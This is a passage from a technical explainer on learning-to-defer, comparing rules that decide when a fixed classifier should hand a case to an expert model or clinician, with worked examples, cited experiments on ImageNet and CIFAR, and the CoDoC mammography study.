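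Jitkrittum and colleagues built such an expert using ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, 119 of them dogs. The small model, MobileNet V2, was trained on all the classes. The expert, the larger EfficientNet B0, was trained on every dog image and a varying share of the others. The researchers compared a confidence threshold with a rule that subtracts the small model's confidence from the expert's. The second rule is only a benchmark, since it runs the expert on every image and so saves no computation. It barely improved on the threshold when the expert was trained on all the non-dog images. When the expert was trained on only 4% or 2% of them, the second rule was significantly more accurate, because it mostly deferred dog images while the threshold also deferred others.

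The expert's confidence is also an unreliable guide here. An EfficientNet trained only on dogs was often highly confident about images of other things, so a deferral rule that relied on this confidence could wrongly send those images to the expert.

*Noisy labels.* If the labels for certain classes are random, the model and the expert both perform at chance level on them. The model's confidence is low, so a threshold defers these cases to the expert without improving accuracy, while the best rule leaves them with the model. To test this, Jitkrittum and colleagues randomised the training labels of 0, 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, with an 8-layer network as the model and a 14-layer network as the expert. With noise present, learned rules beat the threshold over a large range of deferral rates, because they could avoid deferring images that the expert was also likely to get wrong.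 A rule trained on both models' mistakes also did significantly better on a version of Mini-ImageNet with a noise rate of 60%, using a narrow and a wide network of the same depth.

The same argument should apply whenever the input does not settle the answer, whatever the reason. For example, a blurred scan may leave a radiologist guessing as much as the model, and the best response is probably to take a new scan.

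*Distribution shift.* Cases in use may differ from those in training, so confidence that matched accuracy in training may no longer do so. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained on 500 images from each of some CIFAR-100 classes and only 50 from each of the others, then tested on equal numbers from every class. The model again had 8 layers, while the expert had 56 and did better on the rare classes. Learned rules gained little or nothing over confidence when no classes were rare, but showed clearer gains with 50 and then 75 rare classes. The most successful rule identified images from the rare classes and deferred them. The experiment combines two problems, because the shift made the model's confidence less reliable and the expert's advantage uneven. It covers only changes in how common each class is, and Jitkrittum and colleagues leave other shifts, such as completely new kinds of input, for later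 work.

### Learning the expert's advantage

A practical rule has to predict the expert's advantage without calling the expert. Jitkrittum and colleagues train a small network $g$ to do this, using held-out cases with outputs from both models. They try three prediction targets for $g$.

| Name | What $g$ learns to predict | When the rule defers |
|---|---|---|
| Diff-01 | 1 if only the expert is right, −1 if only the model is right, 0 otherwise | $g(x)>c$ |
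| Diff-Prob | The expert's probability for the right answer, minus the model's | $g(x)>c$ |
| MaxProb | The expert's confidence | $g(x)$ minus the model's confidence is above $c$ |

Diff-01 is the most directly linked to the best rule. For cases that look alike, the average of its target is exactly $e_h(x)-e_m(x)$, and training a network with squared error pushes its output toward that average. Diff-01 is also the only one of the three that suits a human expert, because it needs a record of right and wrong answers but no probabilities. MaxProb does not need the correct answers, but it has the same weakness as the dog specialist, whose confidence could be high on images outside its specialty.

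The rule's quality depends on how well $g$ estimates the advantage. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that the rule's excess loss is at most twice the root-mean-square error of the estimate. A root-mean-square error of 0.05 could therefore add up to 0.10 to the loss, as much as the whole loss of the best rule in the running example. The excess is usually smaller, because an error in the estimate matters only if it moves a case across the threshold. Other losses for training a rejector optimize the deferral decision directly.

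The network in these experiments took as input the ten highest probabilities from the fixed model, the entropy of those outputs (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the labels) and the predicted label, but not the image itself. The predicted label lets the network account for the expert's specialisation. If the model predicts "terrier" with 60% confidence, a dog specialist will probably help, but it probably won't if the model predicts "teapot" with the same confidence. However, $g$ cannot distinguish between two images on which the model's outputs are identical, even if the expert is good at one and bad at the other.

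Since $g$ uses the cheap model's outputs, the system must run that model on every case, including the ones it defers. OpenTrain's *Is Escalation Worth It?*, a summary of a study of language-model cascades, identifies this as the main limit on how well cascades perform. The optimal rule leaves the cost of running the cheap model out of $c$ because that cost has already been incurred before the deferral decision.

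The learned rules gave better trade-offs than the threshold in the specialist, noise and shift experiments. For the specialist, the gains were largest at low deferral rates, where choosing the right few cases matters most. The approach also extends to longer chains, where the best choice is the model with the lowest sum of expected error and cost. Jitkrittum and colleagues tested a chain of 8-, 14- and 32-layer networks, with a learned rule at each step and noisy labels for 25 classes, and again found a significant improvement over confidence.

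#### When learning does not help

Learned rules add little when the expert's probabilities match the true ones. Predicting the expert's confidence then means estimating how uncertain the answer is, which the model was already trained to do. Learned rules also can't help when the expert's errors can't be predicted from the inputs. The best prediction is then the expert's average accuracy, which is a constant, so subtracting the model's confidence from it is equivalent to using a confidence threshold.

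A learned rule can also do worse than that. In one test, the dog specialist had also been trained on 8% of the non-dog images, which made its advantage harder to predict. Diff-01 overfitted severely, doing well on its training cases but failing to generalise to the test images. This happened even though Jitkrittum and colleagues had penalised large weights and used only two hidden layers, of 64 and 16 units. Each of the 1,000 possible predicted labels needs its own input, so the network had about 66,000 weights. It was trained on 10,000 held-out images, about ten per label, which is probably too few to learn where an irregular expert is reliable.

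This matters for anyone with few expert records. A threshold is a single number, which a few hundred cases can set reasonably well. A developer can guard against overfitting by holding out some cases, plotting both rules' deferral curves on them, and using the learned rule only if it performs better. Giving the learned rule fewer inputs might also help, such as one for "dog" instead of one for each of 119 breeds, if the developer knows in advance which groups of classes the expert is better at.

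All these experiments used image classifiers trained for the task or for a noisy or uneven version of it, so they are weaker evidence about inherited models. They show conditions under which a threshold fails, but not how often a general-purpose model meets those conditions.

### Why calibration does not fix the order

Even with a constant expert, Chow's rule requires the true probability that the model is right, and a developer has only the model's estimate. The usual remedy is recalibration, in which the developer uses held-out cases to fit a function that maps the model's reported confidence to its observed accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence.

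If that function $f$ always increases, it leaves the deferral curve unchanged. A case has $f(s)<t$ exactly when its original confidence $s$ is below $f^{-1}(t)$, so each threshold on the new scale selects the same cases as some threshold on the old one, and any errors in how the cases were ranked remain.

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still rank cases poorly for deferral. Suppose a model reports 80% confidence on two equally common kinds of case, A and B, and 70% on a third kind, C. It is right on 95% of A, 65% of B and 70% of C. The model is perfectly calibrated, because its accuracy on A and B averages 80%. If the expert is equally accurate on all three kinds, the developer should defer B first, but a confidence threshold defers C first. No function of the confidence can separate A from B, since they have the same score.

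Setting separate thresholds for recognisable kinds of case is the simplest way to change the order. *Improving Cascade Routing for Structured Attribute Generation with Heterogeneous Confidence* describes a system where the cheap model either gives a value or abstains, and abstaining can be correct. Raising a single threshold removes doubtful values but also changes how often the system abstains in a way that is hard to control. The proposed rule therefore accounts for the type of output.

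Recalibration still has two uses. It lets a developer calculate the threshold from the cost, as in $1-e-c$, instead of searching for it on held-out data. It can also improve a rule that compares the model with the expert, because it can change the order of the differences between them even when it preserves the order of the model's confidence. Suppose the model's confidence is 90% and 60% on two cases, and the expert is right 95% and 70% of the time. The expert's apparent advantages are 0.05 and 0.10, so the rule defers the second case first. If recalibration lowers the model's confidence to 70% and 55%, the advantages become 0.25 and 0.15, and the rule defers the first case first.

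### Measuring the ranking error

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures how much of this matters in practice. It studies abstention, so there is no expert, and a good rule only has to rank the model's likely errors last. The benchmark is an oracle that drops all the wrong answers before any right ones. For a model with 75% accuracy, the oracle reaches 100% accuracy as long as it keeps no more than 75% of cases. If it must keep 80%, it reaches $0.75/0.80$, or about 94%. The selective classification gap is the oracle's accuracy minus the real rule's, at a given coverage.

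The gap divides exactly into two parts. One is the ranking error, the accuracy lost when the rule keeps cases other than those the model is most likely to get right. The other would remain even with the ideal order, because if the model has a 60% chance of being right on each of several cases, nobody can tell from the inputs alone which ones it will get right. Rabanser and Papernot divide the causes more finely into label noise, a model too weak for the task, ranking error, the limited size of the test sample, and a remainder for imperfect training and distribution shift. Their printed formula for the model's weakness is wrong, since it assigns an error of 1 to a perfect classifier wherever the right label is certain to be 0, but the finding about increasing functions does not depend on that formula.

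Their main test of calibration used temperature scaling, which divides all the network's scores by one constant before the softmax. This can change the order of inputs by confidence only when there are three or more labels, because with two labels the scaled confidence is an increasing function of the original. In their example with more than two labels, a temperature of 3 changes one input's confidence from 0.576 to 0.411 and another's from 0.512 to 0.428, which reverses their order.

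Such swaps made little difference in the experiments. Rabanser and Papernot trained three networks of different sizes on CIFAR-100 and averaged the gap over all levels of coverage. Papernotes' summary of the study, *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, reports that temperature scaling cut the smallest network's calibration error from 0.142 to 0.008 but its average gap only from 0.086 to 0.085. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced the gap to 0.065, since disagreement among the networks reveals doubtful cases that a single network's confidence misses.

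Rabanser and Papernot also tested Gemma 3, Google's open-weight language model, on multiple-choice questions without training it on them, which makes it an inherited model. They used the probability of the first answer token as the model's confidence. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the 4-billion-parameter version answered 59.6% of questions correctly and had an average gap of 0.107. The 12-billion-parameter version answered 74.5% correctly and had an average gap of 0.082. For the smaller version, the gap was only 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions but 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. The oracle uses answers that no real rule could predict, so the gap of 0.316 does not prove that the model ranks noisy questions badly.

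Most of the remedies that reduced the ranking error are unavailable when the model is frozen. The ensemble for Gemma, for instance, consisted of five fine-tuned copies. A developer can, however, train a separate network to predict the frozen model's mistakes. Rabanser and Papernot trained one on a held-out fifth of the training data, using as input the 512 internal features that an 18-layer image network computes just before its answer. On CIFAR-100 and on photographs of car models, the separate network's advantage over the model's own confidence grew as the model trained, even after temperature scaling. On CIFAR-10 there was almost no gain. They measured this advantage by squared error and relative to the first round of training, so it does not translate directly into a better deferral curve. The method also requires access to the model's internal features.

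## Training a deferral rule on top of a fixed model

To train a post-hoc rule, the developer collects cases with known right answers, runs the frozen model on them, and gets the expert's answers to the same cases. The record for each case holds the input, anything available from the model besides its answer (such as label probabilities), and whether the model and the expert were each right. The developer then fits a rejector to these records to predict which of the two should answer, chooses a threshold on its score, and tests the finished rule on cases not used in either step.

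The cases used to train the deferral rule should not come from the model's own training data. A network often gets nearly all its training examples right, so a rule fitted to them would rarely defer. Soen and colleagues therefore split each dataset into three parts, one for training the model and the expert, one for training the deferral rule and one for testing. A developer using someone else's model usually can't check for overlap, because the provider doesn't disclose the training data. Public benchmarks may well be in that data, so the organisation's own recent cases are a safer choice.

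If each consultation has a price, that price determines the threshold for deferring. If the expert can take only a fifth of the cases, the developer ranks 1,000 held-out cases from the strongest to the weakest candidate for deferral and uses the 200th case's score as the threshold.

With a deferral cost of 0.05, as in the running example, a record can take four forms.

| Model | Expert | Cost of acting | Cost of deferring |
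|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0 | 0.05 |
| wrong | right | 1 | 0.05 |
| right | wrong | 0 | 1.05 |
| wrong | wrong | 1 | 1.05 |

The methods below all work from records like these, but they train the rejector to predict different things.

### Threshold correction

The first of the two methods that Narasimhan and colleagues propose estimates both error rates and compares them. Write $\pi_k(x)$ for the estimated probability of label $k$ and $\epsilon(x)$ for the expert's estimated chance of error. The system acts when

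$$1-\max_k \pi_k(x)\;<\;\epsilon(x)+c$$

and defers otherwise. This is the best rule with estimates in place of the true error rates, and a new cost $c$ requires no refitting.

Narasimhan and colleagues get both estimates from one network, which they train with a hybrid loss:

$$-\log p_y(x)+\mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\phi(g_\perp)+\mathbf{1}[m\neq y]\,\phi(-g_\perp),$$

where $\phi(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$ as before. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the labels, and the other two train a separate output to predict whether the expert will be right. The softmax deferral loss estimates the expert's accuracy poorly, and the one-versus-all loss can estimate the label probabilities poorly when there are many labels, so the hybrid takes the better half of each. The expert's chance of error is one minus the probability from the separate output. The paper's own definition of $\epsilon$ omits the "one minus",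 and anyone who implements the method has to restore it.

A developer with a frozen model cannot train the label probabilities this way, but can instead take the model's reported probabilities, recalibrate them on held-out cases, and fit a small separate classifier for the expert's errors. Recalibration is essential. If the model reported 95% confidence throughout group B, where it is right 70% of the time, the rule would compare 0.05 with the expert's expected cost of 0.10 and never defer there.

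### Training the rejector directly

The second method skips the two estimates and learns the decision. The rejector produces a score $r(x)$, with positive values meaning "defer", and training minimises

$$\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y]\;\phi\big(r(x)\big)\;+\;\big(\mathbf{1}[m\neq y]+c\big)\;\phi\big(-r(x)\big).$$

Training the rule is a weighted binary classification problem in which every record appears twice. One copy is labeled "defer" and weighted by the loss from acting, and the other is labeled "act" and weighted by the loss from deferring. When only the model is wrong, the "defer" copy has weight 1 and the "act" copy 0.05, which pushes the score up, while the weights are 0 and 1.05 when only the expert is wrong, which pushes the score down.

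To find the best score, take many cases that look alike to the rejector and let $A$ be the average cost of acting on them and $B$ the average cost of deferring them. Convert the score to a probability, $s=1/(1+e^{-r})$. The average loss becomes $-A\log s-B\log(1-s)$, which is smallest at

$$s^*=\frac{A}{A+B}.$$

The value $s^*$ is the model's expected cost divided by the sum of the expected costs of acting and deferring. It exceeds one half exactly when acting has a higher expected cost than deferring, so the best rule defers when $s^*$ is above one half. In the running example, $s^*$ is $0.30/(0.30+0.10)=0.75$ for group B, which the system defers, and $0.10/(0.10+0.25)=0.29$ for group A, which it keeps.

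The only information the loss needs about the model is whether its answer was right, so a developer with text-only access can use it, provided the rejector reads the input itself. But the deferral cost $c$ is part of training, so the developer has to refit the rejector when the cost changes, though this takes much less compute than retraining the model. Suppose the model errs on 30% of one kind of case and the expert on 5%, while on a second kind they err on 60% and 25%. At $c=0.05$ the ideal scores are 0.75 and 0.67, so raising the threshold would drop the second kind first. But if the cost rises to 0.30, only the second kind is worth deferring, because the expert's advantage there is 0.35, against 0.25 for the first.

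### The 2022 experiments

Narasimhan and colleagues began with two-dimensional synthetic data. One group of cases formed two adjacent clusters, and the other formed two concentric circles. The acting model could learn only straight boundaries, while the expert could learn curved ones but was trained only on the circles. They varied the fixed cost from 0 to 0.50 in steps of 0.05 and repeated the experiment 250 times. Rejector training matched or beat the one-stage losses at most deferral rates. Threshold correction did worse than rejector training because a linear model cannot estimate the probabilities accurately.

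On photographs, threshold correction did slightly better. The experts were larger networks trained on only some of the classes: five of the ten in CIFAR-10, fifty of the hundred in CIFAR-100, and the dogs in ImageNet. The acting models were trained on every class. Both post-hoc methods were more accurate than the one-stage losses at most deferral rates, especially low ones. Low rates correspond to high deferral costs, where one-stage losses underfit, and there they did significantly worse than a small network trained with ordinary cross-entropy that never deferred. A confidence threshold did well at low deferral rates but fell far behind at high ones, because it deferred cases from classes the expert had not been trained on.

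Another test used experts trained on all the classes and measured computation instead of the deferral rate. The two post-hoc methods again clearly beat the one-stage losses, but they only matched or slightly outperformed confidence thresholding.

The acting models in these experiments were all trained on the task with a deferral-aware loss. Threshold correction used models trained with the hybrid loss, and rejector training used models trained with Mozannar and Sontag's loss at $c=0$. The experiments therefore show that adding a fixed cost after training works better than adding it during training, but they don't show how well either rule works on an inherited model trained without data from the task or the expert.

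### Learning only from disagreements

In many records, the model and the expert are both right or both wrong. Deferring on these records doesn't change the loss if consulting the expert carries no penalty, so *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (Clivio, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) drops them. In the remaining records, exactly one of the two is right, so the deferral loss is the error rate of a classifier that predicts which one. Any off-the-shelf classifier can be used, including decision trees, which do not need a smooth loss.

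If the model and the expert make independent errors in the running example, only the expert is right on 28.5% of group B and only the model on 3.5%. The expert is therefore right in 89% of the cases where exactly one of them is right. In group A the figures are 8% and 18%, so the expert's share is 31%. A rule that defers when this share exceeds one half correctly sends group B to the expert and leaves group A to the model.

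This simple method has two drawbacks. First, it discards every record where the model and the expert are both right or both wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and they err independently, only about 180 of 1,000 records remain for training. Second, the classifier is trained to predict which of them is right when only one is, but not how often that happens. Suppose there are two kinds of case, and on both the expert is right 80% of the time when only one of them is. This happens in 5% of cases of the first kind and 50% of the second, so the expert's accuracy exceeds the model's by 0.03 on the first and 0.30 on the second. With a deferral cost of 0.05, only the second kind is worth deferring, yet the classifier gives both the same score.

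The developer can add a fixed cost for deferring by keeping every record, labeling it with the lower-cost option, and weighting it by the difference between the two costs in the table above. A record where only the expert is right gets the label "defer" with weight 0.95. A record where only the model is right gets the label "act" with weight 1.05. Records where both are right or both are wrong get the label "act" with weight 0.05, and including them lets the rule account for how rare disagreements are.

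Clivio and colleagues tested their version on the Tübingen pairs, a benchmark in which a system must decide which of two related quantities, such as an abalone's age and its height, causes the other. The fixed model was a statistical method that used only the numbers. The expert was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was given only a text description. The training half of the data left between 11 and 36 disagreements, depending on the pairing, so they used a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees. They compared it with a rule that sent cases to the expert at random, at a constant rate equal to the expert's share of wins in training.

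| Statistical method | Method alone | GPT-4o alone | Random rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiNGAM | 44.2% | 75.1% | 66.2% | 74.7% |
| bQCD | 69.2% | 75.1% | 73.9% | 79.5% |
| RECI | 65.4% | 75.1% | 73.3% | 77.3% |

The learned rule beat both parties in two of the three pairings. But the test half contained only about 50 pairs, so the largest gain over GPT-4o alone, 4.4 percentage points, amounts to about two pairs. Clivio and colleagues also note that language models are known to have memorised this benchmark, which may inflate GPT-4o's score. The results are still useful because one of the two fixed parties is a general-purpose language model, and the two are mathematically interchangeable when consultation carries no penalty. Gains were larger with simulated experts that were good in three subject areas and bad in two. In one test, a method with 65.4% accuracy and an expert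 with 53.5% reached 87.3% together.

### Density ratios

Soen and colleagues start instead by asking which mixture of cases a given model would do well on. Their *ideal distribution* is the real data reweighted to give the model a low loss, with a penalty for moving far from the real mixture. With the usual penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, each case's weight is proportional to $e^{-\ell/\gamma}$, where $\ell$ is the model's expected loss on cases like it. The temperature $\gamma$ controls the strength of the reweighting, and a low temperature gives hard cases almost no weight.

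The expert also has an ideal distribution, and the rule compares it with the model's. In the running example at $\gamma=0.5$, the model's ideal distribution is 69% group A and 31% group B, while the expert's is 53% and 47%. Dividing the model's share by the expert's gives a density ratio of 1.31 for group A and 0.65 for group B. The system defers where this ratio is low, since those cases are more typical of what the expert does well.

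In general the ratio equals

$$\text{constant}\times e^{-(e_h(x)-e_m(x))/\gamma},$$

so it falls steadily as the expert's advantage rises. Ranking cases by the ratio gives the same order as ranking them by advantage, and each deferral cost corresponds to some threshold on the ratio. A developer who knows the ratio can therefore respond to a new price or budget by moving the threshold.

This ratio depends on the average loss over cases that look alike, but a real dataset usually has only one label for each input, so Soen and colleagues compute the weight from the loss on each record. Every record enters training twice, once in a class called "model" with weight $e^{-\ell_h/\gamma}$ and once in a class called "expert" with weight $e^{-\ell_m/\gamma}$. If the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and $\gamma=0.5$, a right answer has weight 1 and a wrong one about 0.14. A small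 network learns to tell the two classes apart. Its output can be converted into a density ratio, but the conversion is unnecessary in practice because a threshold on the ratio corresponds to a threshold on the network's raw score.

This trainable version can rank cases differently from the advantage, because the average of the exponentials differs from the exponential of the average. For a loss that counts mistakes, Soen and colleagues prove that a suitable pair of temperatures, one for the model and one for the expert, recovers the best rule at a given cost. The two temperatures must differ if the cost is not zero. Moving the threshold to handle other costs is an approximation, but it worked well in their experiments.

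#### How it compares

Those experiments used CIFAR-100 and two collections of medical images, PathMNIST and DermaMNIST. Besides the clean data, Soen and colleagues tested random labels in ten classes, training sets in which most classes were rare, and experts trained on only a fifth of the images outside their specialty. The rejectors' only inputs were features computed from the acting model's label probabilities. The methods did about equally well on clean data. On the corrupted versions, the density-ratio method was usually first or second.

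Diff-01, which predicts the expert's advantage directly, was the strongest competing method and sometimes gave the best results, but it performed very badly with the PathMNIST specialist. On DermaMNIST, with a specialist expert and half the cases deferred, a density-ratio rule gave 76.1% accuracy. An earlier two-stage loss gave 73.5%, which was lower than the 74.2% from deferring cases at random.

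Soen and colleagues also reused the dog-specialist test on ImageNet from Jitkrittum and colleagues. The table shows accuracy with a quarter of the images deferred, for experts trained on 100%, 4% or 2% of the non-dog images. The acting model alone was right on 67.6% of images.

| | 100% | 4% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 70.8 | 43.1 | 34.1 |
| Random choice | 68.4 | 61.5 | 59.2 |
| Confidence threshold | 70.0 | 63.7 | 62.9 |
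| Earlier two-stage loss | 69.4 | 62.1 | 61.2 |
| Diff-01 | 70.2 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| MaxProb | 70.4 | 65.3 | 64.8 |
| Density ratio | 70.2 | 66.5 | 65.9 |

The density-ratio rule has the highest accuracy of these rules in both specialist settings, but its lead over Diff-01 is about the size of the variation between training runs. More importantly, every rule in those two columns does worse than the model alone. Dogs make up about 12% of ImageNet, so deferring 25% forces the system to send many other images to an expert that is bad at them. The published accuracies imply that the 4% expert classifies about 79% of dogs correctly, compared with 71% for the model. Deferring all the dog images and nothing else would raise overall accuracy to about 68.5%. The tables start at a deferral rate of 25%, so they show which rule loses the least accuracy when the system must defer too many images.

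The comparison with the earlier two-stage loss is also less fair than it looks. Soen and colleagues adapted that loss to a single expert with a cost of 0.05, and their formula gives a weight of −0.05 to records the expert gets wrong. Where the expert is almost never right, training can reduce this loss without limit, which may partly explain why it performed poorly.

The acting models here were trained without any information about the expert, so they are a better test of a post-hoc rule than the 2022 models. However, they were still trained on the task.

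### Choosing among several experts

With several experts, the rejector gives a score to every option, including the frozen model, and picks the highest. In 2023 Anqi Mao and three colleagues introduced a loss for training such a rejector after the model. As Clivio and colleagues restate it, the loss is

$$-\sum_{j=0}^{n} \big(1-c_j\big)\log p_j(x),$$

where option 0 is the model, the others are the $n$ experts, $c_j$ is the cost of using option $j$ on that record, and $p_j$ is the softmax of the scores. The best $p_j$ is proportional to the expected value of $1-c_j$, so the cheapest option gets the highest score.

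Suppose the running example has a second expert, a larger model with an expected cost of 0.15 in both groups. The ideal probabilities are then as follows.

| | Acting model | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Group B | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The model keeps group A, and the first expert still gets group B. Adding experts doesn't change the frozen model's label scores, which avoids the damage that extra experts cause in one-stage training. But it does bring the routing scores closer together. The highest scores here lead by only about 0.02, so the rejector needs enough data to tell similar options apart.

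*A Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer Approach for Multi-Task Learning* (Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) instead weights each option by the sum of the other options' costs, so an option gains weight when the alternatives have higher costs. With one expert and the logistic loss, the resulting loss is the rejector loss of Narasimhan and colleagues. The weighting also allows costs above one, which arise when the answer is a number and the loss measures how far off it is. Montreuil and colleagues apply it to object detection, where a system must both name an object and locate it. Handing over only one of these tasks makes little sense, so a single cost covers both, and either the model or one expert does both.

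*Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral* derives a two-stage method from the one-stage loss for numerical predictions by holding the predictor fixed and dropping the terms that no longer change.

Narasimhan and colleagues suggest another design, in which the models are ordered by size and each has its own deferral function. The system goes through them from smallest to largest and uses the first one whose function does not defer. A router that chooses among all the models at once can send a hard case straight to the largest, but if each function in the chain needs its own model's output, the system has to run the case through each smaller model first.

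Either design requires more records, because a loss that compares all the options needs every expert's answer on each training case. This is practical when the experts are models, since the developer can run them all on every case. With five human specialists and a thousand scans, each specialist would have to read every scan. Published tests often use well-known image datasets. For example, the two-stage experiments in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* use CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

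### CoDoC: when a diagnostic model should defer

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) studied a medical problem closer to that of a developer who cannot change the model. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (final version in *Nature Medicine*, July 2023) describes CoDoC, a system that decides whether an existing diagnostic AI or a clinician should read a scan. They note that regulation, intellectual property and engineering often leave a hospital with a "locked" model, so CoDoC uses only the model's confidence score.

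For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. The developer first chooses a weight $\lambda$ that sets the importance of sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the system catches) relative to specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). CoDoC then estimates how the scores are distributed for each combination of diagnosis and clinician's opinion. When a score is high enough for the AI to report disease, deferring helps if the patient is healthy and the clinician would say so, and hurts if the patient is ill and the clinician would miss it. CoDoC weights these two outcomes by their estimated frequency at that score and by $\lambda$, and defers wherever the expected gain is positive.

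CoDoC smooths the estimated distributions so that each case also provides information about nearby scores, which settles where the upper and lower limits on the score should lie. The developer chooses the amount of smoothing on separate validation data. A simpler approach would try different limits and keep the pair that performs best on past cases. But disease is rare in screening. The British data used to fit the rule contained only 243 cancers among 12,169 cases, and many pairs of limits can perform equally well on such a sample.

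The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In British screening, two readers normally examine each mammogram, with a third opinion if needed.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% |
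| CoDoC, deferring to the first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% |

Dvijotham and colleagues report that CoDoC cut false positives by 25% compared with double reading while finding as many cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. The workload figure is consistent with their finding of 1.4 fewer readings per case, since double reading takes slightly more than two. The false-positive figure is harder to reproduce, because the rate in the preprint's results table falls from 3.9% to 3.1%, a reduction of about a fifth.

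The preprint also describes CoDoC with a single reader as more accurate than double reading, at 15% of one reader's workload. Specificity was 0.4 percentage points higher, but sensitivity was 3.2 points lower, which means about 13 more of the 414 cancers were missed. Few screening programmes would call that an improvement without first deciding how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed cancer.

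Results were more striking on a second American dataset, where specificity rose from 84.5% for radiologists to 90.9% for CoDoC at the same sensitivity of 96.7%. But the test half contained only about 30 exams with malignant lesions, so that sensitivity probably means 29 of 30 were detected.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on five commercial products that read chest X-rays for tuberculosis. It reduced false positives by 5–15% for three of them without reducing sensitivity. The researchers show that no rule based on the confidence score could have significantly improved results for the other two.

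These models are still not inherited in the full sense, because their makers trained them to detect the same diseases. In the tuberculosis test, though, the makers were other companies, and CoDoC worked without changing their products. For breast cancer, some of the cases used to fit the rule had also been used to develop the diagnostic models. This breaks the usual requirement to fit the rule on held-out records, but it probably made the rule worse rather than inflating its measured performance, because the test cases were separate.

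Google DeepMind (2023) described the setting as "hypothetical" when it announced the published version. The mammography test used past readings, so it could not show whether radiologists would read differently if they saw only the cases an AI had deferred to them.

*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a later paper that cites CoDoC, applies the idea to liver disease. It describes a decision model for staging fibrosis, or scarring, from CT scans. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, while the AI was better at early fibrosis. The combined system reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7–92.0%.

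## How much accuracy is lost when the model cannot be retrained

A post-hoc rule can make good use of a fixed model, but it can't improve the model on the cases it doesn't defer. In the running example, the best rule keeps group A and defers group B. Suppose the developer could retrain this model, but its capacity is so limited that improving on one group makes it worse on the other. The expert handles group B anyway, so the developer would trade accuracy there for accuracy on group A.

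| | Frozen model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on group A (60% of cases) | 10% | 3% |
| Error rate on group B (40% of cases) | 30% | 50% |
| Accuracy when used alone | 82% | 78.2% |
| Loss when the rule defers group B | 0.10 | 0.058 |

With two possible answers, an error rate of 50% means the retrained model does no better than chance on group B. Its accuracy over all cases drops by 3.8 points, yet the loss of the combined system falls from 0.10 to $0.6\times0.03+0.4\times0.10=0.058$. Freezing the model therefore raises the system's loss by 0.042, but a developer who compared the two models by accuracy alone would still choose the frozen one.

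The retrained model depends more on the expert and the rule than the original model does. If the expert left, its loss would be 0.218, compared with 0.18 for the original. If the rule mistook some B cases for A cases, each mistake would add 0.40 to the loss on average, compared with 0.20 for the original. Even so, the rule would have to misroute more than half of group B before the original model became the better choice.

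### A bound on the cost of freezing

The same comparison works for any task. Let $h$ be the frozen model and $r_h$ the best rule for it. Let $h^*$ and $r^*$ be the best model and rule that a developer could train together, and write $L$ for the deferral loss. Since the developer could also use $r^*$ with the frozen model, $r_h$ must do at least as well:

$$L(h,r_h)\;\le\;L(h,r^*).$$

Now compare $L(h,r^*)$ with $L(h^*,r^*)$. Both systems send the same cases to the same expert, so their losses on those cases are identical and cancel. Only the kept cases differ, which gives

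$$L(h,r_h)-L(h^*,r^*)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[(1-r^*(x))\,\big(e_h(x)-e_{h^*}(x)\big)\big].$$

Freezing the model reduces accuracy by at most its excess error over the retrained model, counted only on cases that the best system would not defer. In the running example this bound is $0.6\times(0.10-0.03)=0.042$, which is exactly the accuracy lost. The models' errors on group B are not counted because the best system defers those cases. Over all cases, the frozen model's error is 0.038 lower than the retrained model's.

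The bound can overstate how much freezing the model increases the loss, because the rule can defer cases to the expert when the model does badly on them. Suppose the frozen model erred on 40% of group A. The bound would be $0.6\times0.37=0.222$. But the best rule would now defer group A as well, at a loss of 0.25 per case, so the actual increase would be $0.6\times(0.25-0.03)=0.132$.

If the frozen model already gives the most likely answer on every input, freezing it loses no accuracy, because no retrained model can have a lower error rate on any input, whatever the expert is good at. Retraining a model to specialise helps only when it must give up accuracy on some inputs to gain it on others.

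### The worst case for a well-trained model

In *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, Charusaie and colleagues study how much accuracy a developer can lose by freezing a model that is as good as ordinary training can make it. They compare joint learning with two-stage training, which they call "staged" learning. In staged learning, the developer first picks the model with the lowest error rate from a class $\mathcal{H}$, such as all networks of a certain design, and then picks the best deferral rule for it from a class $\mathcal{R}$. In joint learning, the developer picks the best pair of model and rule together. The theory assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so any difference comes from choosing the model before the rule. It covers tasks with two labels and no fixed deferral cost.

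The result depends on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of each class, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, classifiers that answer "yes" to the right of some point on a line and "no" to the left have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single point either label, but with two points, they can never answer "yes" on the left one and "no" on the right one. Classifiers with flat boundaries in a space of $n$ measurements have a VC dimension of $n+1$.

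Write $d(\mathcal{H})$ and $d(\mathcal{R})$ for the dimensions of the two classes. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between staged and joint learning for the worst possible data and expert, but with the most favourable classes of those dimensions. The theorem is

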